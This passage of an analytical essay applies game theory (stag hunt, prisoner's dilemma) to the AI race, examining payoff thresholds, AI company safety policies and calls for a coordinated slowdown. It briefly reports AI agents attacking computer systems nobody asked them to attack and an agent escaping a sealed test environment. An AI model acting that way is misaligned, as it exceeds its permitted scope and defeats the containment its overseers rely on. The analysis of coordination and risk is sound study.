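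In a version of the village that matches Davis's suspicion, twenty households will always help, sixty never will, and only twenty are waiting to see what the others do. If the prediction is that eighty will help, at most forty will, and half of those will come because they believed something false. Twenty is the only prediction that can come true. A cynic who tells everyone this does the twenty undecided households a favour, because it saves them from working for neighbours who were never going to help.

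Sabien worries about cynics who live in something more like the first village. He writes that people from frightening places give friendly advice that suits their own lives, and so make things worse for people who live somewhere better. He includes overprotective parents, and describes getting dirty looks for letting his child, who is not yet two, climb ropes with a possible six-foot drop onto metal. A warning about the drop may be exaggerated and may well spread anxiety, but it doesn't change the height of the drop, so it isn't self-fulfilling in the way that a warning about the neighbours can be.

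People should be careful about announcing a prediction that may help cause what it predicts, but this effect is a poor reason to hide it from someone who is about to take a risk. One household in the first village can't bring out the other fifty-nine by becoming more optimistic. If everyone else expects twenty households to come, a household that comes hoping for more will waste a day, and a friend who knew that should have told them. Announcing an optimistic prediction that few people believe can make many households waste a day. If only a third of the sixty believe that eighty households will come, forty come, and twenty of those would have stayed at home had they known how few would come.

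The neighbour can avoid much of the problem by being more precise. "Only twenty will come" is true in both villages if everyone expects it. In the first village, the neighbour can truthfully add that "sixty more would come if they expected half of us to", so that people know the outcome could be different and what would have to change. If the neighbour leaves this out, those sixty households look like shirkers even though they are willing to come.

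The neighbour can say this honestly only if they know which of the two villages this is, and last year's turnout of twenty would be the same in both. One could ask each household in private what it would do if half the others came. Fischbacher and Gächter did much the same in their experiment, but their participants had real money at stake. Villagers answering a survey would not, and some would probably promise more than they meant to do.

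## Whether the AI race punishes cooperation or only misplaced trust

In the irrigation example, most people in one village stayed home because they expected little of the others, while most in the other village were unwilling to help. People disagree about which village the race to build advanced AI resembles. If the race is a stag hunt, developers who would gladly pause may keep building only because they expect their rivals to. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, more trust would not produce a pause.

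### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that no pause could hold. He expects whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps with a lead of only a few months. Governments that took AI seriously enough to worry about its safety would also see that if they fell behind, they might never catch up. He therefore finds the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". Either side could abandon the treaty and race to superintelligence, and each would fear that the other was about to.

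Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from an AI safety advocate as anyone could be, made a similar argument in 2026 by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and nobody uses them because the other side would retaliate. Ash argues that with AI, building it and firing it are the same act. If one country paused while another secretly built an AI and kept control of it, the first would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence can't work unless P(doom) is well above 50 per cent.

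Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for expecting a treaty to fail: governments would be tempted to break out, and they would fear that others will. A government that knew for certain its rival had stopped would lose that fear but might still be tempted, and only the temptation would make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

### When the temptation disappears

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and works out when the temptation exists. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause, with these results:

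- If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0.
- If one side builds, it wins the race. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.
- A winner that keeps control of its AI gains W, and the other side loses W.
- With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides lose D. This q is the P(doom) of building.

The post assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's control over its AI matters.

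Suppose that winning is worth 10 and a catastrophe costs 90. One side's average results are then as follows.

| | Rival pauses, P(doom) 5% | Rival builds, P(doom) 5% | Rival pauses, P(doom) 20% | Rival builds, P(doom) 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

When P(doom) is 5 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both paused than if both built. When P(doom) is 20 per cent, a side that builds while its rival pauses loses 10 on average and would do better to pause too. Each side should then build only if its rival does, which makes the game a stag hunt.

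If q is P(doom), W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe, building alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. This is worse than the 0 from a mutual pause when q is above W/(W + D), and at that point the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. The change comes at a P(doom) of 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50 per cent is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is just as bad as winning is good.

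Some people may think winning the race would be better than cooperating. A reader of the post suggested that the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for their own values, and that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual decision-maker live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that government officials aren't taking longer lives into account, but that the heads of AI companies might be. If so, the race could be a stag hunt for a government but a prisoner's dilemma for some of the executives it regulates.

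Others had already questioned whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. An early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) had shown how competition could lead teams to skimp on safety. Katja Grace objected to the arms race comparison in TIME in 2023, pointing out that people can talk, make commitments and check that others keep them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for someone purely selfish. Katzke and Futerman (2024) described the race as a trust dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that it could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In their model, a country that speeds up improves its chance of being first but exposes everyone to a shared risk. If the expected gain is larger than the risk, each country speeds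 up whatever the other does. If it is smaller, the countries can settle into either caution or a race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, still starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other.

### How much trust a pause requires

The post's payoffs imply a belief threshold for pausing, although the post doesn't calculate it. In the example with a P(doom) of 20 per cent, a side that pauses while its rival builds loses 8 more than if it had built (26 instead of 18), and a side that builds while its rival pauses loses 10 more than if it had paused. Pausing therefore has the lower expected loss if the probability that the rival will pause is above 8/(8 + 10), or about 44 per cent.

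The same calculation works for any values of q, W and D. The loss from misplaced trust is (1 − q)W, and the gain from well-placed trust is qD − (1 − q)W. These add up to qD, so pausing is better when the chance that the rival pauses is above (1 − q)W/(qD).

The post assumes that losing the race is exactly as bad as winning is good. If losing is worse, misplaced trust does more harm and the threshold rises, as the last column shows. In both columns, a catastrophe is assumed to be nine times as bad as winning is good.

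| P(doom) | Trust required if losing costs W | Trust required if losing costs 3W |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pausing is never better | Pausing is never better |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

The required trust falls quickly as P(doom) rises. A more dangerous technology is less worth building alone, and a side gives up less by letting its rival build it, because the rival will probably lose control of it anyway.

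Just above the point where the game becomes a stag hunt, however, pausing is the better choice only if a side is almost certain that its rival will pause too. The post's conclusion is therefore less encouraging than it sounds. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put P(doom) at 10 per cent or more, and argues that an agreement with China should be possible by these estimates. Someone whose estimate was exactly 10 per cent, and who thought a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning was good, would have to be completely certain that the rival would pause for pausing to be even as good as building. If the same person thought a catastrophe 99 times as bad, a 9 per cent chance that the rival would pause would be enough.

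Fear of losing never turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that is sure its rival has paused has no race to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might repeat the Cold War reasoning of "Better dead than Red". Such officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. But suppose an official puts P(doom) at 20 per cent and thinks that losing to the rival and extinction would each be nine times as bad as winning would be good. This official should still pause if they think the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to pause.

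In a stag hunt, expectations can be self-fulfilling, as in the first irrigation village. With the payoffs in the first table and a P(doom) of 20 per cent, two governments will both build if each thinks the other is 30 per cent likely to pause, but both will pause if each thinks the likelihood is 50 per cent.

### Refusing to pause without cynicism

People can therefore refuse to pause without thinking badly of anyone. Someone who puts P(doom) at 5 per cent, and thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, would build even if every rival was certain to pause. Evidence that the rivals are trustworthy wouldn't change this person's decision. Ash may be an example, since he says he adopts the safety advocates' assumptions only for the sake of argument.

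If P(doom) is lower still, and losing the race isn't so terrible, the two sides may not want a mutual pause. Suppose P(doom) is 2 per cent, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −5 and a catastrophe is worth −90. If both sides build, each gains about 0.65 on average, more than the 0 each would get from a pause. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Neither side lets the other down by building, because neither wants the pause.

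Expecting a rival to build powerful AI isn't necessarily cynical, because the rival may be honest and kind but think the danger is small. It would be Dark World thinking to assume that the rival recognizes the danger and would cheat anyway, or that its warnings about safety are a trick to slow others down.

Amadae's test for a stag hunt, asking whether you would cooperate if the other person already had, also helps tell these attitudes apart. Someone who says "no" either thinks P(doom) is low or values winning very highly. Someone who says "yes, but they never would" is making a claim about other people, which could be wrong. Public answers would be less reliable, because a developer that wants to keep building can avoid criticism by blaming its rivals.

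### If the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that making the possible catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone. A player who holds back suffers from a rival's catastrophe just as much as the rival does, so waiting offers no protection. In the 20 per cent example, the risk of catastrophe lowers each side's average payoff by 18 whether one side builds or both do. If the rival is going to build anyway, holding back doesn't avoid that reduction, but building does lower the risk of losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it on average, and Tan finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

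The argument assumes that the rival is racing. Tan says so when comparing this result with that of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan studies one already under way. In the two-player model above, someone who is certain that the rival will build should build at any P(doom) below 100 per cent. If each side is wrongly certain that the other will build, they will run a race that neither wanted.

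The cost of catastrophe also drops out of the decision only if a second builder adds no danger. Suppose instead that the loser's AI can still cause a catastrophe, and that each side independently has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. If both build, the chance that at least one fails is 36 per cent, and each side loses 32.4 on average. A side that pauses while its rival builds loses only 26. Each side should therefore pause whatever its rival does, even without trust. The post's author accepts in a comment that pausing could be the best choice in such cases, depending on how likely the loser's AI is to cause a catastrophe.

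A race could also add danger by leaving everyone less time for safety work. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would substantially increase many risks and is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. Tan's result becomes weaker as the danger added by a second builder increases.

### Secret development and the fear of regret

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational actor would pause, however dangerous superintelligence might be, though the post's author takes the danger of extinction seriously. One reason is that a rival could cheat in secret, since dangerous research might look exactly like ordinary AI development or safety work until it succeeded.

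The two-player model already allows for secret work, because each side has to choose without seeing what the other does. The possibility of secret work is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the chance that a rival will pause, but it does not make building better than pausing when the rival does pause. If a side had a 70 per cent chance of detecting its rival's secret work early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms, the belief threshold in the 20 per cent example would fall from 44 per cent to about 19 per cent.

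The post also argues that the usual way of sustaining cooperation won't work. When players meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation in the next round can deter each from cheating. But superintelligence could end the game permanently in the cheat's favour, so there might be no next round. This objection matters only if players are tempted to cheat on a rival that has paused, and in a stag hunt they aren't. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can sometimes last. Abraham and colleagues analysed a race in which advanced AI might arrive in any round and end the game. They found that mutual caution could last if arrival in any one round was unlikely enough and if mutual caution left the players better off than mutual haste in the meantime.

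The post's most distinctive argument is that people who have no idea what their rivals will do should use minimax regret, a rule for choosing without probabilities. For each option, you work out the most you could lose compared with having chosen correctly, then take the option with the smaller maximum loss. According to the post, the worst regret from pausing is permanent subordination to a rival that cheated, while the worst from cheating is being caught and suffering sanctions or military strikes, which the author considers a limited loss. The rule therefore favours building, though the author concedes in a footnote that this is debatable if the punishment is nuclear war.

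A commenter objected that AIs might be the only winners, in which case the side that cheated would lose too. The author replied that the argument depends on winning being worth something, and that the prize becomes a lottery if the winner might suffer a catastrophe. Including that lottery can reverse the argument's result. With a P(doom) of 20 per cent and the payoffs in the first table, the worst regret is 8 from pausing and 10 from building, so pausing is the better choice under the rule. At 12 per cent, the figures are 8.8 and 2, so building is better. The result changes at about 18 per cent.

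In a choice like this, minimax regret always gives the same answer as assuming the rival is equally likely to pause or build, so it favours pausing whenever the belief threshold is below 50 per cent. According to the post, a side should pause only if it is confident that the chance of the rival cheating is very close to zero. But with the payoffs in the first table, a side with a P(doom) of 20 per cent could accept any chance of cheating below 56 per cent.

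### Leaders, laggards and reckless rivals

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also considers a race in which one side is ahead. The lead doesn't affect the P(doom) at which the game becomes a stag hunt, because a side that builds alone wins whether or not it was ahead, but it does affect how much trust each side needs. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both sides built. In the 20 per cent example, the leader should pause only if the laggard is at least 56 per cent likely to pause, while the laggard needs only a 24 per cent chance that the leader will. The leader needs more trust because it gives up a likelier victory by pausing.

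Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the laggard is harder to persuade to pause than the leader. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. In their formulas, however, one side wins even when both pause, so their "pause" resembles extremely careful development more than a halt. The leader would probably finish first in that case, so the laggard has more reason to hurry.

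Their formulas show how large the difference can be. In their case where the winner gets everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, evenly matched sides face a stag hunt when a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one side would instead win 88 per cent of the time when both behave alike, then at ratios between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader does best to pause even though it knows that the laggard will race. Above 3.6, both pause, and the leader would do so whatever it expected of the laggard.

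The two models give different results because they describe different agreements. The leader gives up more under a complete halt, while the laggard gives up more under an agreement that lets careful work continue. Either side could therefore resist a pause, depending on the terms, without being especially distrustful.

Rivals may also differ in how careful they are. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* raises the concern that those who cheat on a pause will be the most reckless. Suppose a careful side would have a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and its rival a 50 per cent chance. The careful side's belief threshold rises from 44 to 67 per cent, because by racing it might finish first and prevent the rival's more dangerous attempt. The game is still a stag hunt, but concern for safety now gives the careful side a reason to race.

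Aschenbrenner goes further and wants the United States to be far enough ahead to use part of its lead to improve safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the lead reduced the American P(doom) to 8 per cent, building would be better than pausing even if China was certain to pause. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China wouldn't start a war to stop the United States from getting there first. He also seems to assume that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and would care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it. American haste might also push China to hurry, which would shrink the lead and leave less time for safety.

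### More than two developers

The race has more than two participants, and trust is harder to sustain in a larger group, as it was for Sabien's five hunters. Suppose that one developer breaking the pause does as much harm as the lone rival does in the two-player model. With a P(doom) of 20 per cent, a developer still needs at least a 44 per cent chance that everyone else will pause. If there are four others and they decide independently, each must be about 82 per cent likely to pause.

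Roussel and colleagues model only two states, but they expect that adding more would leave fewer conditions in which pausing is rational. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so more people would have to keep to a pause.

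A pause among many developers can fail even if none of them would cheat on an agreement they thought necessary. Suppose each of a developer's rivals has a 15 per cent chance of thinking the danger too small to justify stopping. With four rivals, there is a 52 per cent chance that none of them thinks this, which is high enough to justify a pause by a developer whose P(doom) is 20 per cent. With ten rivals, the chance is only 20 per cent, and the same developer should keep building even if it trusts that all ten have good intentions.

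## What AI companies expect of each other

Company leaders who consider AI dangerous often justify building it by predicting that someone worse will build it if they don't. This argument can be sound, but it can also be Dark World thinking or a cover for ambition, and the companies' own documents often mix the three.

### The emails about Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

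Altman claimed that somebody would build advanced AI whatever he did, which doesn't require thinking badly of anyone. He also claimed that Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, was the wrong company to build it first, but he gave no reason. Musk gave one in February 2016, a couple of months after the two men founded OpenAI. In an email quoted by The Decoder (2024), he told their co-founder Greg Brockman that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk feared what DeepMind would do after winning, whether or not it broke any promises on the way.

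The founders had other motives too. In the same 2015 message, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces at greater length, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get startup-like pay. Fortune (2024) reported an email in which Musk said OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, along with OpenAI's claim that he had tried to make the venture part of Tesla, his car company. OpenAI released that email during its dispute with Musk, so it had a strong incentive to pick one that made him look ambitious. Still, someone who worried only about a single company controlling AI would be unlikely to want OpenAI inside his own company, unless he thought nobody else could pay for it.

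DeepMind seems to have treated the newly founded OpenAI as a threat. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman wrote that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers "to try to kill it". This was hearsay, and companies often outbid each other for staff. Later, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk started another AI company. Each new company strengthened Altman's first claim, because it added another developer that would carry on if the others stopped.

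Whether a careful newcomer makes the world safer depends on how much the added competition makes every company rush. Suppose an incumbent would have a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while a newcomer would have a 20 per cent chance and would win the race half the time. The newcomer's entry would lower the overall risk to 25 per cent. But if competition made both companies cut corners, adding 6 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk would be 31 per cent and the newcomer should have stayed out. Someone who defends entering only on the grounds that the incumbent is more dangerous ignores the risk added by competition.

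### Anthropic's reasons for building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gives a mixture of reasons for building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Only the second reason depends on Anthropic having rivals. The benefits also matter to Amodei personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

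In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads others to improve by setting an example. When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. This is a hopeful kind of elicitation, because it works as long as rivals want the same staff, even if they don't have good intentions. However, the evidence is Amodei's own impression, and the method probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A company might publish more safety research to attract engineers, but it is unlikely to give up six months of progress for them. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead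 speeds up the whole field.

He considers a full pause both infeasible and undesirable. His reasons include the danger of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So even proof that every rival would honour a pause might not persuade him to join one.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

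Both companies have written their expectations of rivals into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the AI abilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. By severe harm, the framework means a disaster that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or one that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

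OpenAI's rule has considerable merit as a form of conditional cooperation, because the company may relax a safeguard only after a rival has actually released a system, and must do so openly. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon. A second such model adds less danger than the first, because an attacker can already use the rival's. OpenAI could truthfully conclude that dropping its own safeguard would make little difference, even though the missing safeguard would matter a great deal if the rival later withdrew its model. The same reasoning doesn't work for loss of control, because two badly controlled systems can each cause a catastrophe on their own.

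The least careful developer can also lead everyone else to lower their safeguards, much as the lowest number dragged down the others in van Huyck's effort game. If a rival's safeguards rate 2 out of 10, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 3 and still be more protective than the rival, and other companies with similar clauses could follow. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met its conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". When OpenAI later published a separate document to satisfy new laws, it wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

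Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

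Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has lowered its standards, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected rivals to lower theirs. Sabien doesn't discuss AI companies, but Anthropic's decision resembles his Dark World, where people defend themselves before anyone has attacked.

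In Anthropic's defence, if its prediction was right, withdrawing the promise early was more honest than breaking it when it mattered. The company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the withdrawal set a bad example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

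Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. The strongest concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers and engineers or that would double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
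- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic promises to hold back if it is far ahead or if everyone else is careful. In the most worrying case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or can't show that it is being careful, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

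Strong evidence about every competitor is hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors, all careful, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being able to convince Anthropic that it is careful. Anthropic will be convinced about all four only 41 per cent of the time. Companies also hide evidence because they fear one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes outside evaluators' findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may have been prudent, but it leaves competitors with less evidence for judging what Anthropic is doing.

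Anthropic's policy lets it keep building when it is unsure about its rivals, although neither policy simply allows a company to defect first. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise to pause unless it had strong evidence that a rival was going ahead unsafely.

### Why don't the executives simply agree?

Both companies treat their rivals' conduct as something to react to, but the few people who run the leading developers can talk to one another. Someone on LessWrong asked what stops them from agreeing to pause. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all called AI a huge danger. The writer described them as rich, clever and good at getting their way, and doubted that they would fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to check on one another, if they decided together to pause. They would also need China's leader, but the writer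 wondered whether anyone had tried calling him.

Some readers replied that the executives' power depends on their backers. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their power only while their companies make progress, and even Musk, who owns more of his company, needs investors who expect growth. An executive in this position could trust all his rivals and still refuse to pause, because he expects his own backers to replace him if he does. Reassurance from rivals wouldn't help, but a law that bound every company might, since investors couldn't then move their money to a faster one.

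The executives may also not mean what they say about the danger. Startup founders often exaggerate, and investors who hear that a product could destroy the world may conclude only that it is powerful. If the executives privately think the risk is small, they may prefer to build whatever the others do. Or they may believe in the danger but distrust each other for particular reasons. Musk has already made one deal with Altman, and it ended in court. OpenAI complains that Musk predicted its failure, started a competitor and then sued. That history is reason enough for each man to want more than a promise from the other, whatever he thinks of people in general.

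Another reader suggested that an executive might prefer a gamble to a fair division. For example, two companies might have to choose between each having half the world's resources for certain and racing, with a 49 per cent chance each of taking everything and a 2 per cent chance of destroying the world. Someone who thought twice the resources were twice as good would narrowly prefer to share, because half for certain is worth slightly more than a 49 per cent chance of the whole. To prefer the race, an executive would have to value having everything more than twice as much as having half. Others would be right not to trust such an executive, even if he sounded reasonable.

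### The call to slow down

In September 2026 three of these four men spoke publicly in favour of slowing down. Amodei went first, with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He didn't propose to stop training models. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

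Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing didn't mean stopping.

A trusting observer would say the executives had been waiting for one another, as in a stag hunt, all willing to cooperate if they knew the others would. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company that says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Karpf is more suspicious. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and a company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down. But that doesn't explain why Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, unless they thought they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

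If the evaluators publish something that damages Anthropic's business and the company still keeps them on, the cynical explanation will look much weaker. It will look stronger if the other companies keep praising the idea without letting any evaluators in.

### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and a joint slowdown could look like one. According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from collaboration with demonstrable benefits.

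*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". A cynic could suspect that the largest companies want permission to decide how fast anyone may compete, or want somebody to blame when they don't slow down. One way to tell is to see whether each company does what the law already allows it to do without consulting a rival, such as publishing its safety tests, admitting evaluators or setting a limit for itself. A company that does these things while it waits for an exemption is probably sincere about needing one. It should also be willing to accept an exemption that requires officials to attend the talks and forbids any discussion of prices.

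Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to the Associated Press, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Their suspicion is understandable, since customers pay more for less when producers agree to hold back. But the executives may only have been telling one another that they would slow down if the others did. In Cooper's stag hunt, two-way messages allowed pairs of players to reach the better outcome. If company lawyers now advise silence, the executives will have to guess what the others intend.

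A cartel would hold back its products and keep its prices up. So far there is little sign that development has slowed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model was significantly more capable than its best released model. This makes a cartel less likely, but also suggests that the slowdown the executives called for hadn't begun.

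### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss, or perplexity, of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. This figure, which AI companies normally keep secret, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

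Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sealed-off test environment. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

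The September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI is sincere, because OpenAI lost time while its rivals carried on. But a company whose agent has just escaped has its own reasons to stop and investigate, so the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice to keep an agreement. The proposal is even weaker evidence, because a company that meant to go on racing could just as easily propose a limit without a number. It should hardly change anyone's opinion of OpenAI. Proposing a specific limit that its own next model was about to reach would be much more persuasive.

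Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in return and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. He also thought that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

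One company gave away a secret and its rival did the same within two weeks, which is encouraging. Kaplan's objections are reasonable, because a limit on one stage of training could just move the race to the other stage. But a company that wanted to stall would also raise reasonable objections, and Anthropic is using its charts to advertise the strength of a model it hasn't yet released.

That November model could provide a test. If the companies agree on a limit that the model already exceeds, and Anthropic holds it back until it meets the conditions, a cynic will find that hard to explain. But the cynic will probably have been right if every limit they agree on is comfortably above what they have already built.

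## What governments expect of each other

The most important of the agreements between governments that Amodei called for would be between the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based. Each government has to judge whether the other would keep its word, and a wrong guess can make the other less likely to keep it.

### Two models of conflict

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two accounts of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. One arms to protect itself, the other takes this as preparation for an attack and arms too, and the first decides it was right to worry. The standard example is Europe before the First World War. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is watching to see whether anyone will resist. Restraint encourages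 it, as other countries' concessions encouraged Hitler in the 1930s.

A policy that helps under one model does harm under the other. Threats may stop an aggressor but make a frightened state more dangerous, and the reassurance that calms a frightened state tempts an aggressor. Officials who are unsure which kind of rival they have therefore can't assume that a tough policy is the safe choice.

Jervis argues that officials in a spiral often fail to notice it because they know their own weapons are for defence and assume the rival knows this too. If the rival arms in response, they conclude that it must be planning an attack. They can end up as sure of its bad faith as Dulles was of the Soviet Union's, even if they armed first.

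Suppose American officials are deciding whether to tighten controls on AI chip sales to China, and also hope China will later keep to a pause. These invented figures show how likely China would be to do so.

| | If China is mainly afraid | If China mainly wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| New chip controls | 40% | 20% |
| No new controls | 60% | 10% |

The officials would expect the controls to make the pause more likely to hold only if they thought there was less than a one in three chance that China is mainly afraid. Even if they thought the chance was higher, they might want the controls in case there is no pause, since having fewer chips would slow China down.

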